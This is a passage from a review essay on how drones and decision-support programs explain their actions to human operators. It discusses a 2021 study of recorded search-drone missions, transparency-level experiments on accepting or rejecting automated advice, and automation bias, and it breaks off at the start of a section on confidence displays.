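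According to SoS-VO, the Carnegie Mellon team evaluated the framework on a realistic industrial control system. The team also extended its work to notices that prepare an operator for an upcoming task. For example, a search drone could warn its operator that it is approaching what may be a person and will need a decision within half a minute.

The weak point of this calculation is the source of its probabilities. Only experiments with people can establish how often an explanation helps an operator catch a mistake. The chance that a particular descent is a mistake has to come from the drone's own software, usually from its confidence in the detection. If the weather model assigns high confidence to mist that isn't there, the calculation will favour giving no explanation when the operator most needs a reason to look at the video.

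## An experiment with recorded search missions

In a 2021 study, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed people recordings of searches in which drones descended in mist, followed a person or changed their route. They stopped each recording just after a drone had explained its behaviour and asked the viewers what was happening. They mainly wanted to know whether people can follow explanations from several drones at once, and whether explanations make people more likely to accept a drone's mistakes. The study is small, but it covers the same actions that the operator in the river valley would have to understand.

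### The display and its first trial

The DroneResponse screen maps the flight paths of four drones, each in its own colour. A panel on the right shows each drone's status, battery level and video. In the first design, a label next to the drone's icon on the map named the event. A separate coloured box showed the action, the reason and the operational changes, such as the new speed and altitude. The operator could acknowledge the behaviour, suspend it or change its settings. To check a report of mist, the operator had to read the label, match the drone's colour to the panel and look for haze in that drone's video.

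In a first trial, 26 of the 30 final-year students in a course on drone software watched recorded missions, wrote down what they thought was happening and suggested improvements. The drones on the map flew in a simulator, controlled by the real DroneResponse software. The video came from YouTube and the researchers' own drones. The researchers added weather to it in a video editor and used a vision model called YOLO to draw boxes around people.

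When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all. (No whole number out of 26 students gives 83%, so the figure probably leaves out a few answers.) The students already knew how drones work and only had to watch, so an operator who also had to talk to a rescue team would probably have done worse.

### Four changes to the display

The researchers first put everything about an event in one place by adding the video frames to the explanation box, next to a description of the event. They did this because a student had complained that the pieces of an explanation were scattered across the screen, and because firefighters had said in earlier design sessions that once they had found a victim, they would want to concentrate on the victim alone.

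To cut down on reading, the revised display opens this box only when the drone's confidence in its decision is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it puts a border in the drone's colour around that drone's entry in the side panel, as a hint to look at the video there. This leaves more room for doubtful decisions, but the box also stays closed when the drone makes a mistake with high confidence.

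A short pop-up next to the drone's icon now shows both the event and the drone's response, for example that it is flying lower and slower because of mist. This placement should make viewers less likely to attribute one drone's behaviour to another.

The last change was for emergencies, such as the failed return to the launch point. The first design showed the drone's request for a pilot in a line of text under the explanation. In the revised design, the drone's status in the side panel changes to a request for human control, which blinks along with an icon of a handheld controller.

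The main study used only the revised display, so its results can't show how much better people did with it than with the first design, or which of the four changes helped.

### The recordings and the viewers

Each of the five recordings lasts about 90 seconds and shows one or two drones changing their behaviour. The researchers scripted the false reports.

| Recording | What the drones reported and did | What was really there | Mission status perceived correctly | Median workload |
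|---|---|---|---|---|
| False person | Person detected; drone tracks it | An object on the ground | 23% | 66.0 |
| Real mist | Mist detected; drone flies lower and slower | Mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two events, brief explanations | Mist detected, one drone flies lower and slower; person detected, another tracks | A person but no mist | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| Two events, detailed explanations | The same | A person but no mist | 32% | 84.5 |
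| Failed return | One drone can't return and requests control; another re-plans its route | Both events were real | 49% | 74.0 |

The results in the last two columns come from people without drone experience, whom the researchers recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each had to pass a short observation test, then watched one randomly chosen recording in the role of an emergency responder, such as a firefighter. They earned two dollars for about 13 minutes' work.

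Of the 109 crowd workers who passed the test, the researchers excluded two who hadn't watched the whole recording, 31 whose answers were vague or irrelevant and one whose answers were incomplete. That should leave 75, but the analysis includes 78, so one of these numbers is wrong or the categories overlap. Excluding the 31 matters more than this discrepancy, because people who couldn't follow the mission may well have given vague answers, and leaving them out would make the display look easier to understand than it was. If more of the 31 had watched the detailed explanations than the brief ones, excluding them would also distort the comparison between the two.

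The researchers also recruited seven experts from among their own contacts. These experts were pilots, drone developers and drone-vision researchers with one to five years' experience. Each watched all five recordings in random order, which gave 35 responses from only seven people.

The vision model, YOLOv3, is several generations old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes. Its age doesn't undermine the comparisons, because the mistakes were scripted, but it limits how far they apply to present-day operators, who would see false reports far less often than in three recordings out of five.

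### Brief and detailed explanations

People understood the drone well when a recording contained a single event. Everyone who watched the recording with real mist knew what the drone had done and why, and 87.5% of those who watched the one with the false person knew what the drone was doing.

Crowd workers found two events at once much harder to follow. With brief explanations, 64% were aware of both events and understood what the drones were doing about them, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that detailed explanations from several drones reduce awareness when time is short, and that a display should show only what the operator needs for an immediate decision.

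The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups were too small to establish it. The paper doesn't give the number of viewers for each recording. An even split would put 15 or 16 people in each group, and the percentages for the false person fit a group of 16. But the 48% requires a group of at least 21, so the split may have been uneven.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how uncertain the result is. With 16 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

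√(0.64 × 0.36 / 16 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 16) ≈ 0.17

or about 17 percentage points, slightly more than the 16-point difference itself. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 18 points in favour of detailed explanations to 50 points in favour of brief ones. Even groups of 25 would leave a standard error of about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a study would need about 150 viewers per recording.

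There was no mist in either recording, so a viewer "aware of both events" knew that one drone had reported mist but could have wrongly believed the report. The figures of 64% and 48% therefore measure how well people followed the drones' accounts of what was happening, not whether they knew what was in the valley.

The results for each event suggest that detailed explanations may have drawn attention to the wrong drone. With brief explanations, 88% of participants were fully aware of the detected person, which was the event the search was for. With detailed explanations, 87% were aware of the mist report, which was false. If everyone noticed at least one event, as the paper reports, and the figures all use the same standard, about 61% noticed the person when the explanations were detailed.

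Even this is uncertain, because only 25% of those who saw the detailed explanations recognised that the drone had switched from searching to tracking after it found the person. If 48% understood both drones' actions, at least 48% should have understood the tracking. Perhaps many noticed that the drone was following someone without realising that its task had changed, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

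With the brief explanations, six of the seven experts were aware of both actions, though not of the operational details. With the detailed explanations, five found the person in the video but weren't sure about the other event. This agrees with the crowd workers' results, although the two counts don't measure quite the same thing.

The written comments are better evidence that time was the problem. Crowd workers' most common complaint was that things happened too fast. They made it 22 times, 19 of them about the recordings with two events. One expert wrote, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone". One crowd worker noticed the mist report but never checked whether there was any mist. The worker instead checked whether the drones were at different heights, in case their paths crossed, which was sensible for a supervisor but used up the time for checking the report.

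### Accepting a false report

To study automation bias, the researchers asked the crowd workers multiple-choice questions about what had triggered a drone's action, how its speed and height had changed, and whether the action was justified. People who saw a drone respond correctly to mist scored an average of 62.5% on mission status. Those who saw a drone track something it had wrongly identified as a person scored 23%, even though nearly all knew what the drone was doing.

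Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't show this, because every viewer received explanations of some kind. Testing it would require a group that watched the same drone follow the same object without any message. Those viewers might have judged the object for themselves and seen that it wasn't a person. They might equally have assumed that the drone had found someone because it was following something, or not noticed that it had left its search pattern.

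The comparison between the false person and the real mist also has problems, because the recordings differ in more than whether the drone was right. Mist spreads across the whole picture, but an object on the ground may be small and hard to make out. Of the 15 complaints from crowd workers about difficulty recognising objects in the video, ten concerned the false person and only one the real mist. Those ten complaints could have come from more than half of the group of about 16 viewers. Some viewers may have accepted the drone's label because they couldn't tell what the object was.

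The questions may also have been easier to answer in the mist case. They were about speed and height, and the message about mist already stated that the drone was flying lower and slower. A message that a drone is tracking a person gives no information about either. Part of the gap between 62.5% and 23% may therefore come from this difference between the messages. A fairer test would use similar footage for both cases, with a real person in one and a dummy in the other.

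Most people also didn't simply accept what the drone reported. Of those who watched the false person, 81% examined the video or mentioned wanting to look at it, about the same as the 83% for the real mist. Somebody who looked at the video and couldn't identify the object needed a closer or clearer picture, and wasn't showing automation bias.

The evidence for automation bias is stronger when two events coincided. In the recordings with the false mist, most viewers reported watching video from at least one of the two drones, but only about 20% reported watching both. The others left at least one report unchecked while the evidence was on the screen. These figures rely on viewers' written accounts of where they looked, because the researchers didn't track eye movements.

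These two recordings also come closest to testing whether more explanation does harm, because they contain the same events. Viewers perceived 39.5% of the mission status correctly with brief explanations and 32% with detailed ones, even though the detailed version included video frames that should have made the false mist easier to spot. The difference is too small to prove anything with groups of this size. Viewers of the detailed version may also have scored lower because reading the box left them less time to watch the video, rather than because they found the drone more convincing.

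Five of the seven experts accepted the false person, including some who knew a great deal about how vision models fail. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. In the recording with brief explanations, all seven confirmed the real person, but only two realised that the mist was false. The drone was confident about the mist, so under the threshold rule the display withheld the detailed box with the video frames and didn't help the experts catch the error.

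### Asking for help

In the recording of the failed return, the drone sends a different kind of message, reporting that it needs a pilot. Six of the seven experts were aware of the failure and said they would have taken manual control. Among the crowd workers, 70% were aware of both drones' actions, more than in either of the other recordings with two events.

The blinking icon may have helped, but nobody saw the same failure without it for comparison. The request was also accurate, and viewers could understand it without comparing it with anything in the video. Saying that one would take control is also easier than doing it, because a pilot has to pick up the controller, select the right drone, work out which way it is facing and stop it from crashing.

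The timing of such a request may matter as much as its wording. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which concerns drones that hand control back to a person, describes an earlier experiment on warnings before a takeover. People liked an early warning with an explanation best, and they preferred an early warning without an explanation to an explanation that arrived with the request. These results show what people preferred, not how well they took over, but they suggest that a drone with a failing battery should warn its operator and explain why early enough for the operator to read the explanation before having to take over.

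### Workload and the recommendations

The crowd workers' median workload ratings on the NASA-TLX were highest for the two recordings that combined the false mist with the real person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that the failed return was less demanding, despite its two events, because viewers could follow it without switching between the map and the videos. The complaints about matching colours on the left of the screen with colours on the right fit this explanation.

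The workload ratings don't support the case for brief explanations, though, because the median was practically the same with brief explanations (86.0) as with detailed ones (84.5). If brief explanations did improve awareness, they didn't do it by making the task feel easier.

The researchers recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information, because participants correctly reported four details on average, whatever the number of events. They compare this with the traditional estimate that short-term memory holds five to nine items, and attribute the lower number to stress and the need to remember the rest of the mission. But participants saw an unfamiliar display only once, whereas a real operator can look at the screen again. The study also didn't compare displays with three, four and six items, so four is a reasonable starting point for a designer but not an established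 limit.

Another recommendation is to leave out operational details such as the exact change in height and speed. The detailed box contained these numbers along with video frames and longer text, so the experiment can't show which of them hindered operators. Operators also need the numbers to project when the search will finish, but none of the reported results measures how well they can do this. A display could instead give the new finishing time, which would take fewer words.

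The recommendation to group related information has mixed support. Some viewers of the detailed explanations used the pictures in the box, and one mentioned that they showed the detected person. But viewers of these explanations were also less aware of both events. Some people looked at the pictures instead of the live video, which saves time but limits them to the frames the software has selected. The researchers also favour icons and animations over text, but they did not compare the two for the same event.

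The researchers' advice on priorities is easier to accept. When two drones act at once, the display should give more detail about the action that is less certain or could do more damage to the mission. Following a possible victim would normally take priority over a change in the weather, and one expert said the weather alert was confusing and seemed unimportant. The researchers acknowledge that operators will then miss some of what the drones do. In a search, operators could miss that mist is making the person detector unreliable.

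They suggest that explanations of doubtful detections should encourage the operator to inspect the video and confirm or reject the report. They expect this to work better than a confidence score alone, but they didn't test it. In the case of the falsely reported person, most viewers had already looked or wanted to look, so encouragement would have to come with a better view, perhaps from a second pass by the drone.

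### Interactive studies since 2021

The viewers couldn't stop a drone, move its camera or ask it anything. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and planned an interactive study with more experts, but neither that study nor a replication seems to have appeared. Agrawal's dissertation, *Human-Drone Collaborations in Human-on-the-Loop Emergency Response Systems* (2022), includes the user studies and also examines how people intervene in drones' decisions and how responders can share information through augmented reality.

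Members of the same group later tested what happens when people do act. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) looked for human inputs that lead a drone into danger. They first ran large numbers of tests with simulated people, then repeated selected ones with real people and simulated drones, and finally ran some in the field. In one test, set in a 20-knot wind, the pilot raises the throttle during take-off and changes the flight mode in flight, and then the mission commander orders the drone home. Such tests can reveal where operators lose track of what a drone is doing and might need an explanation, but they don't compare explanations.

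*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a search simulation in which the operator has to approve every suspected target, because vision models mistake rocks and tree limbs for people. When a detection is only moderately confident, the drone scans the area around the object again. Meanwhile, the operator gets a temporary alert and can look if there is time. If the second scan doesn't raise the confidence, the drone drops the detection. Otherwise, it stops and waits for the operator. The second scan would give the operator the better view that was missing in the false-person recording, but it would take some search time.

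Their simulation also includes a program that advises the operator on what to do next. In a preliminary experiment, its advice and the drones' alerts appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressure to answer the alerts and often missed the advice, so the researchers put both in one list, in different colours. This experience supports grouping information, in a setting where people were working with the drones.

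*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) compared supervision with and without alerts. Novices supervised three or six simulated robots and corrected those that strayed from their planned routes. A deviation occurred every five seconds. In half of the conditions, a warning appeared in a list beside the map, and in the other half, people had to notice the deviation on the map themselves. They were more likely to fixate on the alerts when the display included them. The warnings concerned deviations that were also visible on the map, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have believed false warnings. But the 2021 study lacked this comparison, and a similar design with false sightings could show whether explanations increase automation bias.

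Later results don't all favour showing less detail. In *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023), 25 students assigned search teams with the help of a model that predicts where a lost person may have gone. They saw its predictions in four versions, from simple rings of probability to lines for all the simulated routes the person might have taken. The most detailed version led to the most accurate decisions but also the slowest. Ratings of how well people understood the model rose with detail up to a point, then fell. In a second experiment, however, the most detailed of the three fixed versions received the highest ratings.

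In Wang's first experiment, the search paused while people studied the map, but in the recordings the drones kept flying while people read. A detailed explanation could therefore be practical when a drone is holding its position until someone confirms a sighting, while a few words beside the drone's icon might work better when it is already descending. An experiment could test this by giving the same explanation to operators whose drones wait and operators whose drones continue.

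## Experiments on explained recommendations

Much of the research on explanations uses a simpler situation than a search in progress. A program recommends a plan, such as sending one of two unmanned vehicles, and waits for a person to accept it or choose the alternative. The program is sometimes wrong, and the researchers know when, so they can count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and compare the results across displays that reveal more or less of the program's reasoning. Unlike the study with recorded missions, some of these experiments include a display that gives no reasons.

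### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, presented in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) and adapted from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The model divides what a display can show about an automated system into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and any uncertainty about them.

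For the drone in the river valley, Level 1 information would be that it is descending to 22 metres and still searching. Level 2 would add that it has detected mist and is flying lower so its camera can still pick out a person. Level 3 would add that the search will now take forty minutes instead of ten, and that the weather model's score only just passed its threshold. The message on the DroneResponse display covers the first two levels but gives no prediction.

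Each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one below, but a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also do not expect transparency to always increase trust, because someone who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

Later researchers often treat uncertainty as a separate addition to the predicted outcomes. They also disagree about what belongs at the top level of transparency. It contains predicted outcomes in one experiment, warnings about uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third. A finding that "high transparency" helped or hurt people therefore means little without a description of what the screen showed.

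### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run several experiments with one such task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a student sees a map with a search area and two unmanned vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, how easily others could detect it and fuel use, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score counts for that mission. Symbols on the map show weather and other factors that raise or lower a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path. A program called the Recommender presents the better vehicle as Plan A, and the student has about half a minute to accept it or choose Plan B.

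An example with invented numbers shows how the Recommender can go wrong. Suppose time counts for 40% of the decision, discoverability for 40% and fuel for 20%. Vehicle 1 would arrive in 30 minutes and vehicle 2 in 36. Vehicle 1 also uses less fuel, but vehicle 2 is harder to discover. Vehicle 1 is therefore better on criteria worth 60% of the decision. But a thunderstorm on its path increases its time to 44 minutes, so vehicle 2 is now better on both time and discoverability, which are worth 80%. If the Recommender doesn't account for the storm, it will still name vehicle 1 as Plan A.

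The low-transparency display shows how the program ranked the importance of the three scores, but not how it calculated them. To catch the error, the student has to calculate the scores from the map. The high-transparency display adds a bar for each vehicle's score, a symbol above the bar for every factor that the program included, and a green outline around the better bar. The storm that the program missed has a symbol on the map but none above vehicle 1's bar, which still reads 30. A student can find the mistake without arithmetic by comparing the map with the graph, but the graph alone seems to show a complete calculation, with a green outline around the wrong bar.

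The Recommender can also include a factor but get its size wrong. In some missions the error is too small to change which vehicle it should recommend, so students can't simply reject every plan that contains an error.

### Reasons that helped people catch errors

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier American experiment in which people directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a program recommended a plan and offered a second choice. Each person completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight. The acceptance and rejection rates below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The last two columns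 are calculated from the group percentages and are approximate.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity d′ | Response bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

The reasons helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. With the statements about uncertainty, people accepted about as much right advice but rejected another 14% of the wrong advice. One such statement was that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed was uncertain. It may have helped by pointing to a particular part of the plan that might be wrong. People took no longer to decide, and their workload did not increase.

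The explanations in this experiment were always accurate. The program went wrong only because it lacked outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions, so participants had to notice when a sound argument left out something they knew. A drone operator faces the same task when the drone slows down for fog without allowing for a storm the operator knows is approaching. The task is harder when the drone falsely reports mist, because the explanation itself is wrong.

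In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), 53 students did a similar task, defending a base with the help of a planning program called IMPACT. Its advice was right in five of eight missions. All three displays gave reasons. The second added predicted outcomes, and the third also added uncertainty. Bhaskara quotes a statement from an early report of the work, which said that it was uncertain how long a search would take and that the program assumed the man would be found quickly. An operator who knows the area may have good reason to reject such an assumption.

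*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, indicates that people in the IMPACT study made more correct decisions with the fuller displays, but took longer. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues warned that showing uncertainty might make a system seem less usable and less trustworthy. Lower trust may not be a drawback if it leads people to examine advice that is wrong three times in eight.

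### When one more fact did harm

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which giving the reason for a recommendation helped but adding a further detail did not. Participants supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. They also watched camera images for threats and answered questions from their commander. At six points in each of three missions, a program suggested a change of route because of a hazard on the map, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. Messages from the commander confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared, so participants had to connect each suggestion with an earlier message.

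The first experiment had 60 participants, 20 for each of three displays. Those who saw only the suggestion accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions. Those who also saw a reason, such as dense fog, accepted 1.14, about two thirds fewer. The third group saw the reason and the age of the program's information in hours, and accepted 2.65.

The reason probably helped because it named the hazard. Someone who read that the program was avoiding fog could recall the commander's message that the fog had lifted. The age of the report was harder to use, because a four-hour-old report of fog might be out of date or might still be the best information available. Wright and colleagues conclude that such ambiguous information encouraged *complacency*, which they measured mainly by counting wrongly accepted recommendations.

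The participants' decision times don't fit that conclusion very well. If people had stopped thinking about the suggestions, they should have accepted the wrong ones quickly. But the group that saw the report's age took about eight seconds to accept a wrong suggestion, compared with about six for the group that saw only the reason. Some participants may have thought about the age and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

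The group that made the fewest mistakes gave the lowest ratings for trust and usability. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen a display with which people made more mistakes.

In the second experiment, another 60 people could see hazards on both the original and the suggested route, and the program's reasons covered both. They accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestion without reasons, 0.90 with reasons and 1.50 when the display also gave the age of the report. These differences were too small to be reliable. With more evidence of their own, people rejected most of the wrong suggestions whether or not the program explained them.

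They didn't choose much better overall, though. They averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 right decisions out of 18, and accepting every suggestion would have given them 12. These totals imply that they also rejected between a quarter and a third of the right suggestions. Seeing more of the situation apparently made them more sceptical of the program in general, as well as better at catching its errors.

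### More acceptance without more rejection

The Australian experiments had a different result. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 missions each. The Recommender was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. Both displays showed its final scores, but only the fuller one showed which factors it had included and how much each had changed the score. Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and accepting its advice counted as a hit only if that judgment was also correct.

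The fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%, cut the time taken for correct decisions from 18 seconds to 13.5, and slightly reduced workload. With the simpler display, people used correct advice less when it came from the less reliable program, but this difference disappeared with the fuller display. Seeing the calculation helped them recognise good advice from a program that was often wrong, and so reduced disuse.

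The fuller display did not help people reject bad advice. With the more reliable program, the condition most like supervising a drone that is usually right, people with the fuller display rejected practically the same share of wrong plans (65%) as people with the simpler display (67%). With the less reliable program, people with the fuller display rejected 76% of wrong plans.

The drop from 76% to 65% is weaker evidence than the rise in hits. The drop was significant in a planned test, but the interaction between reliability and transparency was not. Each person using the 90% reliable program also saw at most 12 wrong plans, so a few unlucky decisions could change their rejection rate a lot.

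In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people use detail better when they choose it themselves. Students completed 50 missions with the low-transparency display, 50 with the high-transparency display and 50 in which they could choose. The advice was right 80% of the time. The first experiment had 73 students and the second had 88.

The students asked for the fuller display in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although there was no penalty for asking. Twelve students in the first and 21 in the second never asked for it. In the first experiment, they tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder, averaging 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. They did not choose it significantly more often when a wrong decision would cost them more of their bonus. Being able to choose the display did not make students more accurate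 than having either fixed display.

This adds to the case against explaining a drone's actions only on request, since a false report of mist may look perfectly ordinary.

The fixed displays also made less difference than in the group's earlier work. In the first experiment, the hit rate rose from 88% with the low-transparency display to 92% with the high-transparency one. The response bias c moved from −0.30 to −0.48, so people leaned further towards accepting advice. Neither their rejection of wrong advice nor their sensitivity changed reliably. In the second experiment, the hit rate also rose and people decided faster, but sensitivity again did not reliably improve overall.

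Because these results were weaker than expected, the researchers pooled six of their group's experiments, including the two new ones. On average, the high-transparency display led to more hits, higher sensitivity and faster correct decisions, with lower workload and higher ratings for trust and usability. It also strengthened people's tendency to accept advice, but did not reliably change how often they rejected wrong advice.

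Sensitivity can improve even when people catch no more errors. Suppose a person accepts 88% of right advice and rejects 70% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.70 and a c of −0.33. If a fuller display raises acceptance of right advice to 92% and leaves rejection of wrong advice at 70%, d′ rises to 1.93 and c falls to −0.44. The person is better at telling right advice from wrong, but only because they accept more of the right advice.

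That is still useful, because if 80 of every 100 recommendations are right, this person's correct decisions rise from about 84 to about 88. But the person accepts six of the 20 wrong recommendations with either display, so a drone team that wanted an explanation mainly to protect against false detections would get no added protection.

The experiments of Mercado and colleagues and Wright and colleagues show that people's rejection of wrong recommendations can improve. The pooled result also comes from one laboratory, one task and mostly students, so it is strong evidence about the Recommender's display but weaker evidence about explanations in general. The 2024 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, which also tested a confidence display, likewise found that people used advice more accurately with transparency.

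### Why people miss the errors

The Australian researchers' main explanation is that people check too little. Checking takes effort, and when a program is right nine times in ten, people usually find no error. Gegoff and colleagues cite models of attention in which people look at information less when they expect to gain less from it. By this explanation, a fuller display makes an error easier to find, but people who trust the program don't look for it.

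The most direct evidence comes from *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), which varied how much money a wrong decision would cost participants. When a mistake would cost more, participants checked the program's advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. The first of the 2025 experiments used the same kind of incentive but found no effect on rejection. The reason for the difference is unclear.

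The low demand for the fuller display in 2025 and the fast decisions in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment also fit the explanation, but researchers can't tell from either result where people were looking. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have looked at the additional information without understanding it. They recommend tracking eye movements or covering parts of the display so that people have to uncover what they want to see.

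The display's design may be partly to blame. A missed storm shows up as a missing symbol, which may be harder to notice than a wrong number. The green outlines and finished bars also encourage people to accept the program's conclusion. One way to test this would be to compare missions in which the Recommender left out a factor with missions in which it got a factor's size wrong.

Rejection rates are also harder to measure than hit rates, because students see fewer wrong recommendations than right ones. In 50 missions with advice that is 80% reliable, a student sees 40 right recommendations and ten wrong ones. If the student's true rejection rate is 70%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 14 percentage points. For a true hit rate of 90%, chance typically moves it by about five points. One experiment could therefore miss a modest improvement in rejection, although pooling six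 makes this less likely.

People may also need practice before a detailed display helps them. In the second 2025 experiment, students who had the high-transparency display in their first block of 50 missions did no better than those who had the low-transparency one. Among students who saw these displays in the third block, after 100 other missions, sensitivity was clearly higher with the high-transparency display. This comparison is between different groups of students and needs repeating, but it suggests that a single short trial can underestimate the benefit of a detailed display.

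The American results suggest that the content of an explanation matters as well as its length. People were better at rejecting bad recommendations when the display named something they could check, such as a fog hazard that might have cleared or a speed that the program couldn't predict. The Recommender's graph shows a whole calculation and leaves people to find the faulty part. This comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks differed in other ways. Mercado's program was wrong in 37.5% of missions and Wright's in a third, so their participants had more reason to check than people whose program was wrong in 10% or 20%.

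### Learning which drone to send

Researchers used COGLE, a system for explaining the behaviour of autonomous drones, to test whether explanations can teach people what a drone does well. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes missions in which drones deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. In the test, people had to decide which of two drones flown by artificial intelligence was better suited to each mission. The difficulty depended on the terrain, the goals and the drones' flight decisions.

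The system wrote a comparison of what each drone did on a mission, with reasons based on the drones' strengths and weaknesses. It identified these by running experiments on what the drones would do in altered conditions. It also marked risks along the flight plans on a map. In one user study, people saw the explanations after they had made their choice, so that the researchers could test whether they would learn to predict on their own which drone would do better.

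The explanations had only a small effect. Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations given before a decision would be more useful for problems with so many interacting factors. Their study didn't test this proposal, but its result is a reason not to rely on post-flight reviews. An operator might read a good account of why a drone misjudged the mist and still fail to predict when it will do so again.

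### From recommendations to actions already under way

Participants in the recommendation experiments were in the loop. The Recommender did nothing until they chose, and in Wright and colleagues' experiments the simulation paused while they decided. A tendency to accept reports is more dangerous in a supervisor on the loop, because failing to check a report has the same effect as accepting it.

Drone operators often work under high time pressure while other tasks need their attention. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a fuller display could make up for having less time to decide. The 2025 paper summarizes earlier research as showing that transparency does not appear to offset the harm done by either high time pressure or competing tasks.

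Students in the vehicle-selection task could also check advice against a map that was always right, whereas a drone operator has to compare a report of mist with a video that may be unclear. The students saw one recommendation at a time and learned after each mission whether they had chosen correctly. An operator may have several drones changing course at once, and may never find out that one of them descended without good reason.

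Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the 17 experiments they reviewed by what the human had to do. In six, participants responded to a program's proposals; in five, they supervised automation and could intervene; and in six, they only watched. The review found promising effects on situation awareness and performance when people responded to proposals or supervised, usually without more workload. Some of the supervision studies concerned drones. Showing a drone's past, present and planned flight path improved awareness, and there was some evidence that people began evasive manoeuvres sooner. The results were less encouraging when people only watched. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants without expertise in the field, and some had as few as ten participants.

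Experiments in simulated nuclear power plants come closer to the situation where automation moves from advising to acting. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports experiments with licensed operators. In two of them, clearer displays of what individual automatic components were doing improved performance. In a third, a program took over the plant's start-up procedures and separate displays showed its activities, but the benefits did not reappear. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these displays detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's condition less. They may have watched the displays of the program's activities instead of the plant itself, much as a drone operator might read about the mist instead of looking at the video.

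Information that helps people judge a plan can be less useful when they are watching a machine act. Bhaskara describes a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people monitored a robot moving with a squad of soldiers. Freeze tests showed that seeing predicted outcomes improved people's understanding of the robot's reasoning and of what would happen next. When the display also showed uncertainty, this advantage was no longer clear. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, seeing uncertainty had helped people reject bad plans. A person choosing between plans can use this information to decide what to check, but for a person following a moving robot it may be one more thing to interpret.

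These differences help explain an apparent conflict with the recorded search missions, where 48% of viewers followed both drones' actions when given detailed explanations and 64% did when given brief ones. That result is uncertain, and the conflict also arises partly because the recordings tested whether people could keep track of two events at once, while the recommendation experiments tested whether they made the right choice about one.

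Practice and layout may explain some of the remaining difference. The viewers saw an unfamiliar display for about 90 seconds. Students in the 2025 experiments had about 45 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions, and even then the fuller display didn't improve their decisions in the first block. Each piece of information also stayed in the same place on their display. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the students' faster decisions to icons and graphs, where other studies had used text.

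A shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation, because showing the age of a report did harm in Wright and colleagues' first experiment even though the simulation had paused. A detail can mislead people who have time to read it if they can't tell what it implies. For the drone in the valley, "mist reported four minutes ago" could cause the same problem unless the display also showed whether the drone had checked again since.

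The two kinds of experiment had largely similar results on false reports. Most of the experts who watched the recordings missed a false report of mist, and students with the Recommender's fullest display still accepted between a quarter and a third of its wrong plans. The students had an accurate map and up to a minute to decide. An operator watching hazy video from a drone that is already descending is unlikely to do better just because the display gives more reasons.

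## Displays of the drone's confidence

An operator with several drones can't check every report against the video, so it would help to know which reports most need checking. A confidence display is a number, word or colour that shows the system's estimate of how likely its detection or advice is to be right. If the mist report from the river valley came with a figure of 55%, the operator would have a reason to look at the video, whereas at 99% they might look at another drone instead.

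### What the number refers to

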